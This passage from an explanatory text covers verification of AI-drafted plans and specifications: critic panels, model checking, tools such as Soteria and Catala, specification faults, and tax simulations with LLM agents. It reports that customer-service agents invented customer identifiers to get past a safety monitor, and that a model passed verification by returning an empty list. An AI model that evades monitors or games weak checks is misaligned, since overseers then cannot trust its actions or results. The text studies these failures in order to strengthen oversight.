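Using several different models is the obvious remedy, and Carro and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They gave AI judges right or wrong beliefs about a subject, had them read a debate and then let them discuss it in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be chance. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, with different ages and backgrounds for example, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

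The single-model panels tended to follow the majority. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy in panels of three copies, from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. An organisation with several critics should therefore collect their objections separately and keep the full list, because an objection raised by only one critic may be the important one.

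Critics can also work from different information. Carro and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate clearly helped. Elasky and colleagues say the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. These experiments tested reading comprehension, which is very different from assessing policy, but the principle is easy to apply. If the system that wrote the hospital's plan was given only waiting-list data, the critic could also be given emergency department records and letters from family doctors. Human reviewers can add information too. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people working with AI systems and concluded that its success was probably due partly to facts that the people knew and the model lacked. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

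The third remedy is for people to write a fixed list of questions before they see the draft. The critic must answer every question and quote the passage that supports each answer, and a person checks the quotations. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Elasky and colleagues did not test a question list, but they showed that a critique helps when the judge verifies it, and quotations make verification easier. Ilves suspected that if anyone had used AI to check the gambling bill, they had given it the wrong prompt.

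A list of questions for the hospital might include who would get less under the plan than they do now, and what happens to people who don't qualify. Those questions would lead a critic to the refused patients. In Estonia, a standing question about who would stop paying a tax altogether would have led a critic to the online casinos, even one who missed the misplaced word.

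## Formal verification of a plan

A critic may overlook a breach of a rule or report a breach that does not exist. If people can state the rule precisely, formal verification can give a definite answer for every situation that a world model allows, including combinations of events that no reviewer would think to try.

### Plan, world model and specification

A verifier, the software that runs the check, needs a plan, a world model and a specification. The world model must describe which situations can arise and how they change.

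A state is a snapshot of everything the world model tracks, such as a waiting list of 1,440 people. A transition is a possible step from one state to the next, such as a week in which 80 people join the list and 80 leave it. A run is a series of states connected by transitions.

Many specifications use the operators "always" and "eventually". A condition holds always if it is true in every state of a run, and eventually if it is true in at least one state, now or later. The hospital might require that the list always has at most 1,440 people on it, and that everyone who joins it eventually gets treatment. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so treatment after any wait, however long, would satisfy the second requirement. To enforce a limit of 18 weeks, the specification has to count the weeks each person has waited.

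If every run meets the specification, the verifier can produce a proof. If a run breaks the specification, the verifier can produce that run as a counterexample, which the planner can follow step by step to see what went wrong. Sometimes the verifier runs out of time or memory and produces neither, so it remains unknown whether every run meets the specification.

### Proving the waiting-list limit

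Let L be the number of people on the hospital's list at the end of a week, and let a be the number who join during the next week. The hospital treats 80 people a week, so the next length of the list is

L + a − 80,

or zero if there are fewer than 80 people to treat. Under the stricter referral criteria, a is never more than 80. The specification is that L is always at most 1,440. The proof has two steps:

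1. The list starts at 1,440, so it is within the limit at the start.
2. Suppose the list is within the limit in some week. Since a is at most 80, the list cannot grow during the next week, so it is still within the limit.

Step 2 applies to every week, so the list never exceeds 1,440. Mathematicians call this kind of argument induction.

The limit on waiting times also depends on the hospital treating people in the order they joined the list. The last person on a list of 1,440 then gets treatment in week 18, because nobody who joins later can be treated first.

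If the hospital accepts all 100 referrals instead, the verifier finds a counterexample in the first week:

1,440 + 100 − 80 = 1,460.

The last person on that list waits 1,460 ÷ 80 = 18.25 weeks.

A verifier can also catch problems with a sensible amendment. Suppose the managers reserve five of the 80 weekly places for urgent patients, who skip the queue. Each week, 75 other people join the list and 75 leave it, so its length stays at 1,440. But their wait rises to 1,440 ÷ 75 = 19.2 weeks. The managers would have to shorten the list to 1,350, treat more patients or accept a longer wait.

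### Searching states and proving theorems

Model checking explores the states of the world model until it finds a violation or has covered every reachable state. With list lengths from 0 to 1,440 and 0 to 80 new patients a week, there are 1,441 states and 116,721 combinations of state and weekly arrivals, which a computer can check almost instantly.

The number of states grows very quickly as the model becomes more detailed. If the model recorded how many people remained from each of the last 18 weeks' referrals, with up to 80 from each week, there would be 81¹⁸ combinations, or about 2 × 10³⁴. Model checkers can handle many states as a group, but they still fail on large models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that existing systems could verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies applied model checking to realistic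 tasks with hundreds of actions.

Searching only for counterexamples up to a certain length reduces the work but can miss later problems. If the hospital applied its criteria for a year and then accepted 100 referrals a week, a search of the first 52 weeks would find nothing wrong.

Theorem proving uses general arguments, like the induction above, instead of visiting each state. The same proof works for any starting length and any weekly capacity, as long as no more people join than the hospital can treat. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to planning programs written by language models. It uses Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, to cover every problem of a given type instead of one plan at a time.

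Finding the proof is the hard part, and a failed attempt does not show that the property is false. Language models can help find proofs because the verifier rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Dantas and colleagues report that one such system, DafnyPro, produced correct proofs for 86 per cent of a standard set of problems.

### People outside the world model

The waiting-list proof does not depend on how many people the hospital refuses. If doctors referred 1,000 people a week and the hospital refused 920 of them, every step would still be valid. The proof would hold even if the hospital accepted nobody, and the list would then be empty after 18 weeks.

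The managers could add the refused patients to the model. Let R be the total number refused so far. With 100 referrals a week, R grows by 100 − a and the list grows by a − 80. Together they grow by

(100 − a) + (a − 80) = 20.

The total therefore rises by 20 every week, whatever criteria the hospital uses. Changing the criteria can only move people between the list and the refusals. The total would stop rising only if the hospital treated more people or fewer people needed referral.

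This second proof is more useful to the managers than the first, but the verifier's output would not have indicated that R should be added. Even the larger model leaves out patients' health, so it cannot show how many refused patients become seriously ill.

### Translating plans from ordinary language

People and language models usually write plans in ordinary language, so the plans have to be translated before a verifier can check them. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the translation. Given one example, the models turned each plan and its goal into states, transitions and a temporal formula. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached its goal.

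The plans came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers. The researchers simplified the task to deciding whether each plan was valid. For comparison, they asked the same language models to judge the plans directly. The F1 score combines precision and recall, which here measure the detection of valid plans rather than flaws.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | F1 score (%) | No usable result (%) |
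|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with model checking | 95.89 | 96.30 | 6.87 |
| GPT-5, direct judgment | 99.59 | 99.65 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, with model checking | 52.06 | 51.48 | 34.61 |
| GPT-4o, direct judgment | 80.37 | 79.95 | 0 |

The accuracy and F1 figures exclude plans for which NuSMV could not read the translation. If those counted as failures, GPT-5 with model checking would have classified about 89 per cent of all plans correctly. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it did better and took about a third of the time.

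Translating a plan into a formal model also lets people inspect the model and repeat the check. But the result applies to the translated plan, which may differ from the original. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed even though they did not fully reflect what the plan meant, but did not systematically measure how often this happened.

A translation can follow the grammar of a formal language and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a standard formal language. Its output was grammatical 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5's results above suggest that newer ones translate much better, but a plan that passes verification may still have been mistranslated.

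If one language model writes both the plan and the specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a system for planning farm missions that uses an independent language model as the verifier for this reason. Different models can still share errors, so a person who knows the original policy should also read the translation.

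### Verifying the plans of AI agents

Many workplace rules concern the order of steps. An airline, for example, may require an agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not already flown. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that verifies such rules before an AI agent acts.

In one example, an agent plans to look up a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer made it, and cancel it if that was within the past 24 hours. The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown, so Dafny, an automated theorem prover, rejects it before the agent does anything. The agent then has to write a new plan. Soteria also checks that each action has the inputs it needs and that the plan cannot get stuck halfway.

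The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work such as editing documents. They used four language models and compared Soteria with an agent that had no added safeguards and with three systems that check an agent's actions as it works. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

Soteria had no violations with any model. Its success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's for the same model and set of tasks. The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, in per cent. The last column also counts tasks that an agent completed while breaking a rule.

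| Tasks | Soteria | Best alternative | Best alternative, ignoring violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 88.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Retail (114) | 90.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Computer work (43) | 18.6 | 11.6 | 30.2 |

Soteria finished more of the airline and retail tasks even when rule violations were ignored. By the same measure, it finished fewer of the computer tasks, so its advantage there came entirely from following the rules.

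In the airline tests, verifying plans before the task reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations fell to zero only when He and colleagues added a monitor that blocked forbidden actions during the task. Some plans had not passed every check, and agents did not always follow the plans that had. The same problem arises when officials or doctors depart from a policy, and usually no software can block them.

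Blocking unsafe actions can also work badly on its own. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. Soteria's verified plan gives an agent another way to proceed when the monitor blocks an action.

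The zero-violation result covers only the rules in the specification, which the monitor also enforced. Language models drafted those rules from written policies, and the researchers reviewed them clause by clause. This took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 rules for each set of tasks. The researchers still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results. The proofs also assume that the agent's tools work as described and that the plan contains no loops.

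### What the proof depends on

Verification is reliable for written rules about order, capacity, permission and resources, because a breach shows up as a definite state or sequence of steps. Each proof also depends on facts that someone has to check outside the verifier:

| Type of rule | Example | Fact to check |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent checks for completed flights before cancelling | Flight records are up to date |
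| Capacity | The list never exceeds 1,440 people | The hospital treats 80 people every week |
| Permission | Only the planning commission approves a cooling system | The model gives that power to the right body |
| Resources | Spending never exceeds £3 million | The cost estimates are correct |

Small departures from the world model can matter. If staff illness reduced treatment to 60 people in one week, and 80 people joined as usual, the list would reach 1,460 and stay there, because the hospital would have no spare capacity to reduce it. The managers could verify a more cautious plan that allows for some bad weeks, but they would have to decide how many.

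### Tax and benefit rules

Tax and benefit rules suit verification better than most public policy, because many of them calculate an amount or decide eligibility from a few facts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives the example of a requirement that nobody owe a negative amount of tax. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting given conditions, looks for any input that would produce a negative tax. If the solver proves there is none, the requirement holds for every taxpayer in the model.

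Laws often state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language designed for this structure. Its developers tested it on French family benefits and found an error in the official software.

Exceptions to a rule can conflict. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives a simplified tax law with a general rate of 20 per cent, a rate of 10 per cent for incomes up to $10,000, and a rate of 15 per cent for households with three or more children. A family with three children and an income of $10,000 could owe either $1,000 or $1,500. The tool found this type of conflict by running the law on one case, then using a solver to find a case that would follow a different path through the rules.

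The tool also generated 186,390 test cases for France's housing benefit for tenants in less than seven hours. It found one conflict, between a rule for shared flats and a rule for single rented rooms, which affected people who shared a rented bedroom. A programmer had already found it by hand and asked the authorities about it, but they thought the situation unlikely and did not say which rule applied.

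To test the tool further, the researchers planted 20 faults in the benefit program, such as missing or duplicated exceptions. The tool found all 20, taking about half a second each on average. But it does not fully handle calculations with dates and lists, so it can miss some cases. It also generated households that cannot exist, such as overseas households in a housing zone that has no overseas territory. Lawyers would have to help the programmers exclude them.

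A verifier can show that a law is contradictory, but it has no authority to decide which reading of it applies. *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky, 2026) used an automated theorem prover to help show that an American statute limiting the tax-free profit from selling a home required different results for the same facts. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) works through the case of a couple who sold their house because the wife's job moved. The husband had lived there for several years and the wife for one. One reading gives them a joint limit of $500,000, while the other gives them a total of $375,000, with $250,000 for the husband and $125,000 for the wife.

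Tax regulations have since adopted the separate calculation. Lawsky argues that Congress, courts and agencies, not programmers, should resolve such conflicts. The same tools could help while a bill is still a draft. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, notes that checking an amendment this way would probably require a coded version of the law it changes. Writing that version first could be a large job.

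Language models can now do much of the coding. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used them to turn American tax forms and instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. The best version calculated all 51 test returns correctly, while the best language model working without such a program got 66 per cent right. Lean can check proofs, but the researchers used it to run calculations and tested the program only on examples. A program that got one return in 20 wrong would still pass a test of 51 randomly chosen returns about 7 per cent of the time.

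A correct answer can also hide a mistake in the code. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program that correctly calculated $7,208 for a couple with an income of $42,876. But the programmer had left out the lower limits of three tax brackets, so the program also applied two higher brackets to the couple. It passed the test because one of its answers was right. A solver could have caught the error if the specification had required exactly one tax amount for each couple.

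Sometimes the missing rule is outside the main text of the law. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) studied which Korean companies legally counted as small or medium-sized. A transitional clause, printed after the main text of a 2014 amendment, let some companies keep that status until March 2018. Bae compared a coded version of the law with 10,901 yearly records of companies' self-reported status. Including the clause raised agreement from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. A proof based on the code without the clause could have been valid and still given some companies the wrong status.

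Other rules require a judgment that code cannot make. Bae's example is German hospitals, which must treat a minimum number of cases to offer certain procedures. Insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts". A program can compare the number of cases with the threshold, but a person has to decide whether the doubts are justified. The program can take that decision as an input, and a verifier can check that the correct consequences follow from either answer.

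## When the specification itself is wrong

A proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked language models to write programs, with computer-checked proofs that they met given specifications. One task was to sort a list of whole numbers and remove the duplicates. For the list 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123, the right answer is 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. A model wrote a program that returns an empty list whatever the input, and the proof checker accepted it.

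### Why the empty list passed

The specification had two parts. The output had to be in ascending order, which is true of an empty list because it has no two numbers in the wrong order. The other part applied to every number x:

x is in the output ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the output).

The symbol ⇔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. Suppose the input contains the number 5 and the output is empty. The left side is false, and so is the right side, because 5 occurs zero times in the output instead of once. The condition therefore holds for 5, and it holds for every other number for the same reason.

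The author probably meant two separate conditions: a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input, and no number occurs twice in the output. The empty list fails the first condition because 5 is in the input but not the output.

The faulty version also allows many other wrong answers. The example contains six different numbers, and any selection of them satisfies the specification if it is in order and has no repeats. There are 2⁶ = 64 such outputs, and only one is right.

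The hospital's goal has a similar gap. "Nobody on the list waits longer than 18 weeks" is vacuously true of an empty list, because there is nobody on it to wait. The managers could therefore meet their goal by deleting all 1,440 names.

### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Result | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | A bad plan passes | "Every school has a yearly inspection" allows inspections that last five minutes |
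| Too strong | A good plan fails | "Roadworks must not delay any driver" rules out most repairs |
| Vacuous | The requirement applies to nothing | "The office answers every complaint within five days", when it has no way to receive complaints |
| Contradictory | The requirements cannot all hold | Schools and clinics must each get at least £2 million from a total of £3 million |
| Fitted to a faulty design | The specification repeats the plan's mistake | "Owners pay the $25 fee every year", copied from Kingsland's draft when the water superintendent wanted a single payment |

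The budget contradiction is easy to notice because no plan can pass. A contradiction about who is covered is more dangerous because it makes the requirement impossible to fail. Suppose an office promises a decision within a week to all applicants who are under 16 and have held a driving licence for five years. Nobody qualifies, so the office keeps its promise whatever it does.

In a software specification, the precondition defines which inputs are covered, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the result. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, studied specifications for Java programs, including some from Houdini, an older tool that does not use a language model. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7 per cent of Houdini's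 verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Even so, Houdini had the highest verification rate of any method in the comparison, 94 per cent on one set of programs.

A specification can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. Misu and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model's specification required a small letter to become a capital, but not the matching capital, so turning b into Q was acceptable. It also excluded characters such as "+", which the program handles correctly. The verifier accepted the specification without errors.

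### Trying bad plans and trivial plans

To find out whether a specification is too weak, reviewers can write plans they would certainly reject and see which pass. At least one should be trivial, such as serving nobody or spending nothing. They also need to test a good plan, because a specification that is too strong might reject it.

The next table applies six plans to three versions of the hospital's goal:

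- Version A: nobody on the list waits longer than 18 weeks.
- Version B: everyone referred gets treatment within 18 weeks.
- Version C: version B holds, and the hospital treats at least 80 patients a week.

| Plan | Acceptable? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 20 referrals a week | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Move patients to a "pending review" list after 17 weeks | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
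| Delete every name on the list | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Tell family doctors to stop referring patients | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Count a two-minute phone call as treatment | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hire staff for evening clinics and treat 100 patients a week | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All five bad plans satisfy the managers' original goal. Version B stops three of them, but a plan under which nobody is referred still satisfies it, because once the hospital had treated the 1,440 people already waiting, the promise would apply to nobody. Version C stops this plan because the hospital would run out of patients to treat. The phone call plan satisfies all three versions because nobody defined "treatment".

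Version C is also slightly too strong. If a prevention programme worked so well that only 60 people a week needed the hospital, it would fail version C. The managers could apply the requirement to treat 80 patients a week only while people are waiting, but then the plan to stop referrals would pass again. They would need a requirement about people who are ill but have no referral, who are harder to count.

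Misu and colleagues automated this kind of test for software. Their tool alters a correct result, for example by adding 1 to a number, and checks whether the specification rules out the altered result. It separately reports the share of correct results that the specification allows and the share of wrong results that it excludes. By the second measure, version A scores 0 out of 5, version B 3 and version C 4. Version C would have had a perfect score if nobody had thought of the phone call.

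Reviewers also have to check that the specification covers the right people. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that allowed every right output in their tests and excluded every wrong one, but its precondition admitted none of the inputs it was supposed to cover. A hospital could make the same mistake by writing a generous rule for urgent patients but defining "urgent" so that no patient qualifies. Reviewers could catch this by trying the definition on a few real patients' records.

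### Showing people concrete cases

Reviewers can also show people cases that the wording permits. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would expect 1, 3, 4 because 2 had a duplicate and should be removed entirely. Both readings fit the words, and someone who reads only the request may never notice the second.

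A system called TiCoder looks for such disagreements. It generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder drops the programs that conflict with the answer. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

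An AI system could similarly write several versions of a policy from the same goal and look for people whom the versions treat differently. At the hospital, it might ask about a patient whose appointment the hospital cancels in week 17 and rebooks for week 20. If the waiting time restarts at the cancellation, the patient has waited three weeks; otherwise, the hospital has broken its promise. Managers could say in seconds whether it restarts, but they might not have thought of the question when they wrote the goal.

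Experts can miss gaps when they review a specification's wording. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the output to be in both lists but did not require the output to include all the shared elements, so an empty list satisfied it. An automated test with altered outputs revealed the gap.

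### Writing the specification separately from the plan

If someone writes a specification while looking at a plan, they may describe what the plan does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* using 1,403 human-written contest programs, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three language models received each program and a description of its task, and wrote a specification without knowing whether the program was correct. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

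Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a faithful specification, with little difference between the models. In 185 of 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed. In 111 of those cases the specification reproduced the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak. These counts are approximate because the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgments.

Repeated correction can make this worse. When the models revised their specifications using the verifier's error messages, the total number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 680 to 799. But the number from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models at writing valid specifications, fell slightly, from 256 to 251. Wang and colleagues suggest that continued revision can move a specification towards the faulty program. The same could happen when office staff adjust the requirements each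 time a draft policy fails to meet them.

There is little evidence that writing the specification before anyone has seen the plan makes it more accurate. In one workflow, models worked out the requirements from the description alone before seeing the program, but the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680. The models could still revise the requirements after seeing the program, so an organisation that tries this should probably settle its requirements in advance and ask for a written reason for any later change.

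Writing specifications without seeing the code also made verification harder. For correct programs, 18 per cent of specifications passed when the models had seen the description and the code, but only 9 per cent passed when they had seen just the description and the format of the inputs and outputs. The specifications had to include technical details about the program's loops, which are hard to guess without the code. Policies have no such details, so the drop may be smaller for them.

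### Measurements of AI-written specifications

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined how much a successful verification establishes. They reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and software converts it to an ordinary programming language. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of 1,640 programs. Of those accepted:

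- 94.7 per cent had no postcondition at all, so the proof covered only basic matters such as whether the program finishes.
- 3.4 per cent had a postcondition that did not refer to the separate specification.
- 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that did.

A postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate document, so 1.9 per cent is not the share of useful proofs. About 93 per cent of the programs passed the standard tests, so they were not bad, but the 99.1 per cent is not evidence that they did what users wanted.

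Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to the specification. Even then, 11 per cent of the fully verified programs in one test set and 15 per cent in another failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications and errors in converting the programs or in the tests. As an example of a weak specification, they describe a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

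A program can also be correct even if its specification is poor. In the second test set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, or 41 per cent, also passed checks that included whether the specification allowed correct results and excluded wrong ones.

Missing requirements were common in the Java study as well. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, and 22.7 per cent had no postcondition. One combination of method and model had 255 successes on a set of programs, but every one was the original program with no specification added. Of the accepted specifications, 35.6 per cent both allowed at least three-quarters of the right results and excluded at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When two human raters judged 100 specifications, the result of this test matched their judgement on 67.

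When the coding agent Codex was given these scores as it worked, it produced specifications that met both thresholds for 75 per cent of tasks on one set of programs, up from 60 per cent, and for 41 per cent on another, up from 25 per cent. The final tests used examples that Codex had not seen. Two other agents improved less, and fewer of their specifications passed the verifier.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained lower figures with a stricter test. They asked six models for complete specifications of the HumanEval problems and tried to prove that each specification allowed the right results. The best model succeeded on 28 per cent of problems and the weakest on 1.2 per cent. Of the best model's specifications, 61 per cent passed the first example, and fewer than half of those passed the rest.

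Much of that shortfall may come from the prover, which can fail even when the specification is right. When the same AI prover worked on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, only 30 per cent passed every example.

In this study, every specification that accepted all the correct examples also rejected all the incorrect ones, whereas Misu and colleagues found many weak specifications. The results probably differ because the specifications were selected differently. Yang and colleagues asked for complete specifications and tested them directly, while the Java study started with everything a verifier had accepted, including empty specifications.

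Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a random sample of successful programs and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that were poorly translated from another formal language.

### What carries over from software to policy

The logical results apply to any subject. The tests with bad plans, trivial plans and concrete cases also transfer directly, as the hospital table shows.

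The tendency to copy a plan's mistakes probably also extends to policy documents. Language models write them in much the same way as software specifications, and a fluent draft is at least as persuasive as a faulty program. But none of these studies tested policies, so this is a guess.

The percentages should not be applied to policies. They come from short programs, and some of the models are already out of date. Most of the tests also relied on a correct program that could supply the right result for any input. Five well-chosen examples were enough for Misu and colleagues partly because those examples exercised about 98 per cent of the branches in each program. A policy has no correct version to check against and no list of branches, so reviewers cannot tell what share of the relevant cases they have tried. A hospital's plan also affects other wards, family doctors and people who never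 see the specification, whereas a contest program affects only its output.

### Why no proof can close the gap

A proof connects two written statements, such as a plan and a specification, but part of the intended outcome is unwritten. To prove that the specification matches the intended outcome, someone would first have to write all of it in a formal language. That text would be another specification, whose correctness the managers would also have to question. Lahiri makes the same point about software, where only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

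A verifier can sometimes prove that two specifications are equivalent, which helps when two people have written them separately. Any difference between the specifications is worth discussing. Even if they are equivalent, both writers may have forgotten the same thing.

Examples help identify the intended reading of a specification, but they don't guarantee finding it. A set of k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ readings. Six questions (should the output include 0, should it include 2, and so on) would be enough to pick the right output from the 64 that the faulty sorting specification allows. This works because all 64 possibilities are known. If the intended reading is not among the candidates, asking more questions about them will not reveal it.

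Two specifications can also agree on every example and differ on the next case. The managers might approve 20 cases about referrals, cancellations and phone calls, all of which fit version C with a proper definition of treatment. Those answers would not reveal whether the managers would accept a plan that takes nurses from another ward, because no case mentioned the ward. (Asking people which changes they would accept is a way of looking for effects outside the specification, and needs a list of possible changes to begin with.)

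People's answers can also be wrong or inconsistent. A manager may approve a rebooked appointment when it is described as a three-week wait, but object to it when a patient complains. It makes sense to ask the people affected about some of the cases, and to keep the answers with the specification so that reviewers can recheck them whenever the wording changes.

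## Simulating a policy to predict its effects

A policy's effects depend partly on how people respond to it, so a useful simulation has to predict their behaviour too.

### A simulated hospital

Modellers first create a population, such as a hospital's patients and the family doctors who refer them. In a traditional agent-based model, they then write rules for how its members behave, for example that a doctor refers anyone who has been in pain for six weeks. In newer versions, they give a language model a persona, such as an overworked doctor in a village practice, and the model generates that person's decisions. The modellers run the simulation with and without the policy, giving the simulated people time to adapt in each run. The difference between the runs is the predicted effect.

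Suppose 1 per cent of the people on the hospital's list visit the emergency department each week. Without the stricter criteria, the list reaches 2,480 after a year, producing about 25 visits a week. With the stricter criteria, 1,440 people are on the list and the hospital has refused another 1,040. If the refused patients have the same 1 per cent risk, there are still about 25 visits a week and the simulation shows no effect. If their risk is 2 per cent, because nobody monitors them, there are about 35. The managers can't learn from the simulation which risk is right, so someone has to find out from patients' records or guess.

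A modeller who writes rules for the doctors' behaviour also has to anticipate that doctors may exaggerate symptoms to get their patients accepted. A language model playing a doctor may start exaggerating without being told to, which is a large part of the appeal of personas, but it may also do things no real doctor would.

### The LLM Economist

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to design an income tax. Its simulation has 100 workers and a planner, all played by one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a persona and a fixed level of skill, which the researchers matched to American census data. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose how many hours to work, and their income before tax is their skill multiplied by their hours. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income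 brackets, and the workers share the revenue equally.

A worker's utility, which measures how well off the worker is, equals

(y¹⁻ᵑ − 1)/(1 − η) − ψhᵟ,

where y is income after tax and h is hours worked. The first part rises with income, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The second part is the burden of work. The constants η, ψ and δ determine how quickly extra income loses its value and how unpleasant long hours are. In one version, workers also lose a fixed amount of utility if they are dissatisfied with the tax, which the language model decides from their persona.

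The planner tries to maximise social welfare, the sum over all workers of

utility ÷ income before tax.

Dividing utility by income gives poorer workers more weight. A unit of utility counts four times as much for someone who earns $30,000 as for someone who earns $120,000. But it also means a planner could raise its score by discouraging work. Suppose a new tax leads a worker to work less, so that utility falls from 100 to 90 and income from 50 to 40. The worker's contribution to the total rises from 2 to 2.25, even though the worker is worse off.

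The optimisation has two levels. Workers adjust their hours to raise their own utility under the current tax, and the planner adjusts the tax to raise social welfare once workers have responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The language model's prompts include earlier results, for example that working less reduced a worker's utility, but the model never changes. The planner's prompt also includes the best tax so far, and the planner can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points a year.

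The planner has to give the workers time to adjust to a tax before evaluating it. It reached 62 per cent of the optimal welfare with a tax year of 8 steps and 90 per cent with 128 steps. Doubling the tax year to 256 steps made no further difference.

### Comparing the planner with tax theory

Karten and colleagues compared the planner's tax with American federal rates for 2024 and with the theory of the economist Emmanuel Saez. In Saez's formula, the best tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income is

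(1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + ae).

G is the value to society of an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. With G = 0.25, a = 1.5 and e = 0.5, the best rate is 50 per cent. If people respond half as strongly, it rises to 67 per cent.

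With seven brackets, the planner's tax raised simulated welfare by 93 per cent over the federal rates, and the Saez tax raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez tax also did better in a simpler version with three brackets. These results contradict the abstract, in which Karten and colleagues write that the planner improves on Saez's solutions.

The comparison was also not independent of the planner. With seven brackets, the researchers could not estimate a single value of e, so they tried changes to the planner's own tax and kept the version with the highest welfare. Because this search started from the planner's tax, it was very unlikely to end with lower welfare. The three-bracket calculation also started from the planner's solution. The workers' skills match American data, but their responses to tax come from the language model, so the 93 per cent gain is not a forecast for a real country.

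The simulation also produced an effect nobody had programmed. In a version where three workers elected the planner, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. A reviewer could treat this as a risk to investigate, even if the exact figure means little.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months and got the opposite ranking. Its language-model planner outperformed a Saez tax, federal rates and a market without taxes. The score was equality multiplied by average wealth, so the rankings may differ partly because the two teams measured different things. The score left out inflation, which settled at about 8 per cent under the planner and was lower under the Saez tax.

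### Searching for a package of policies

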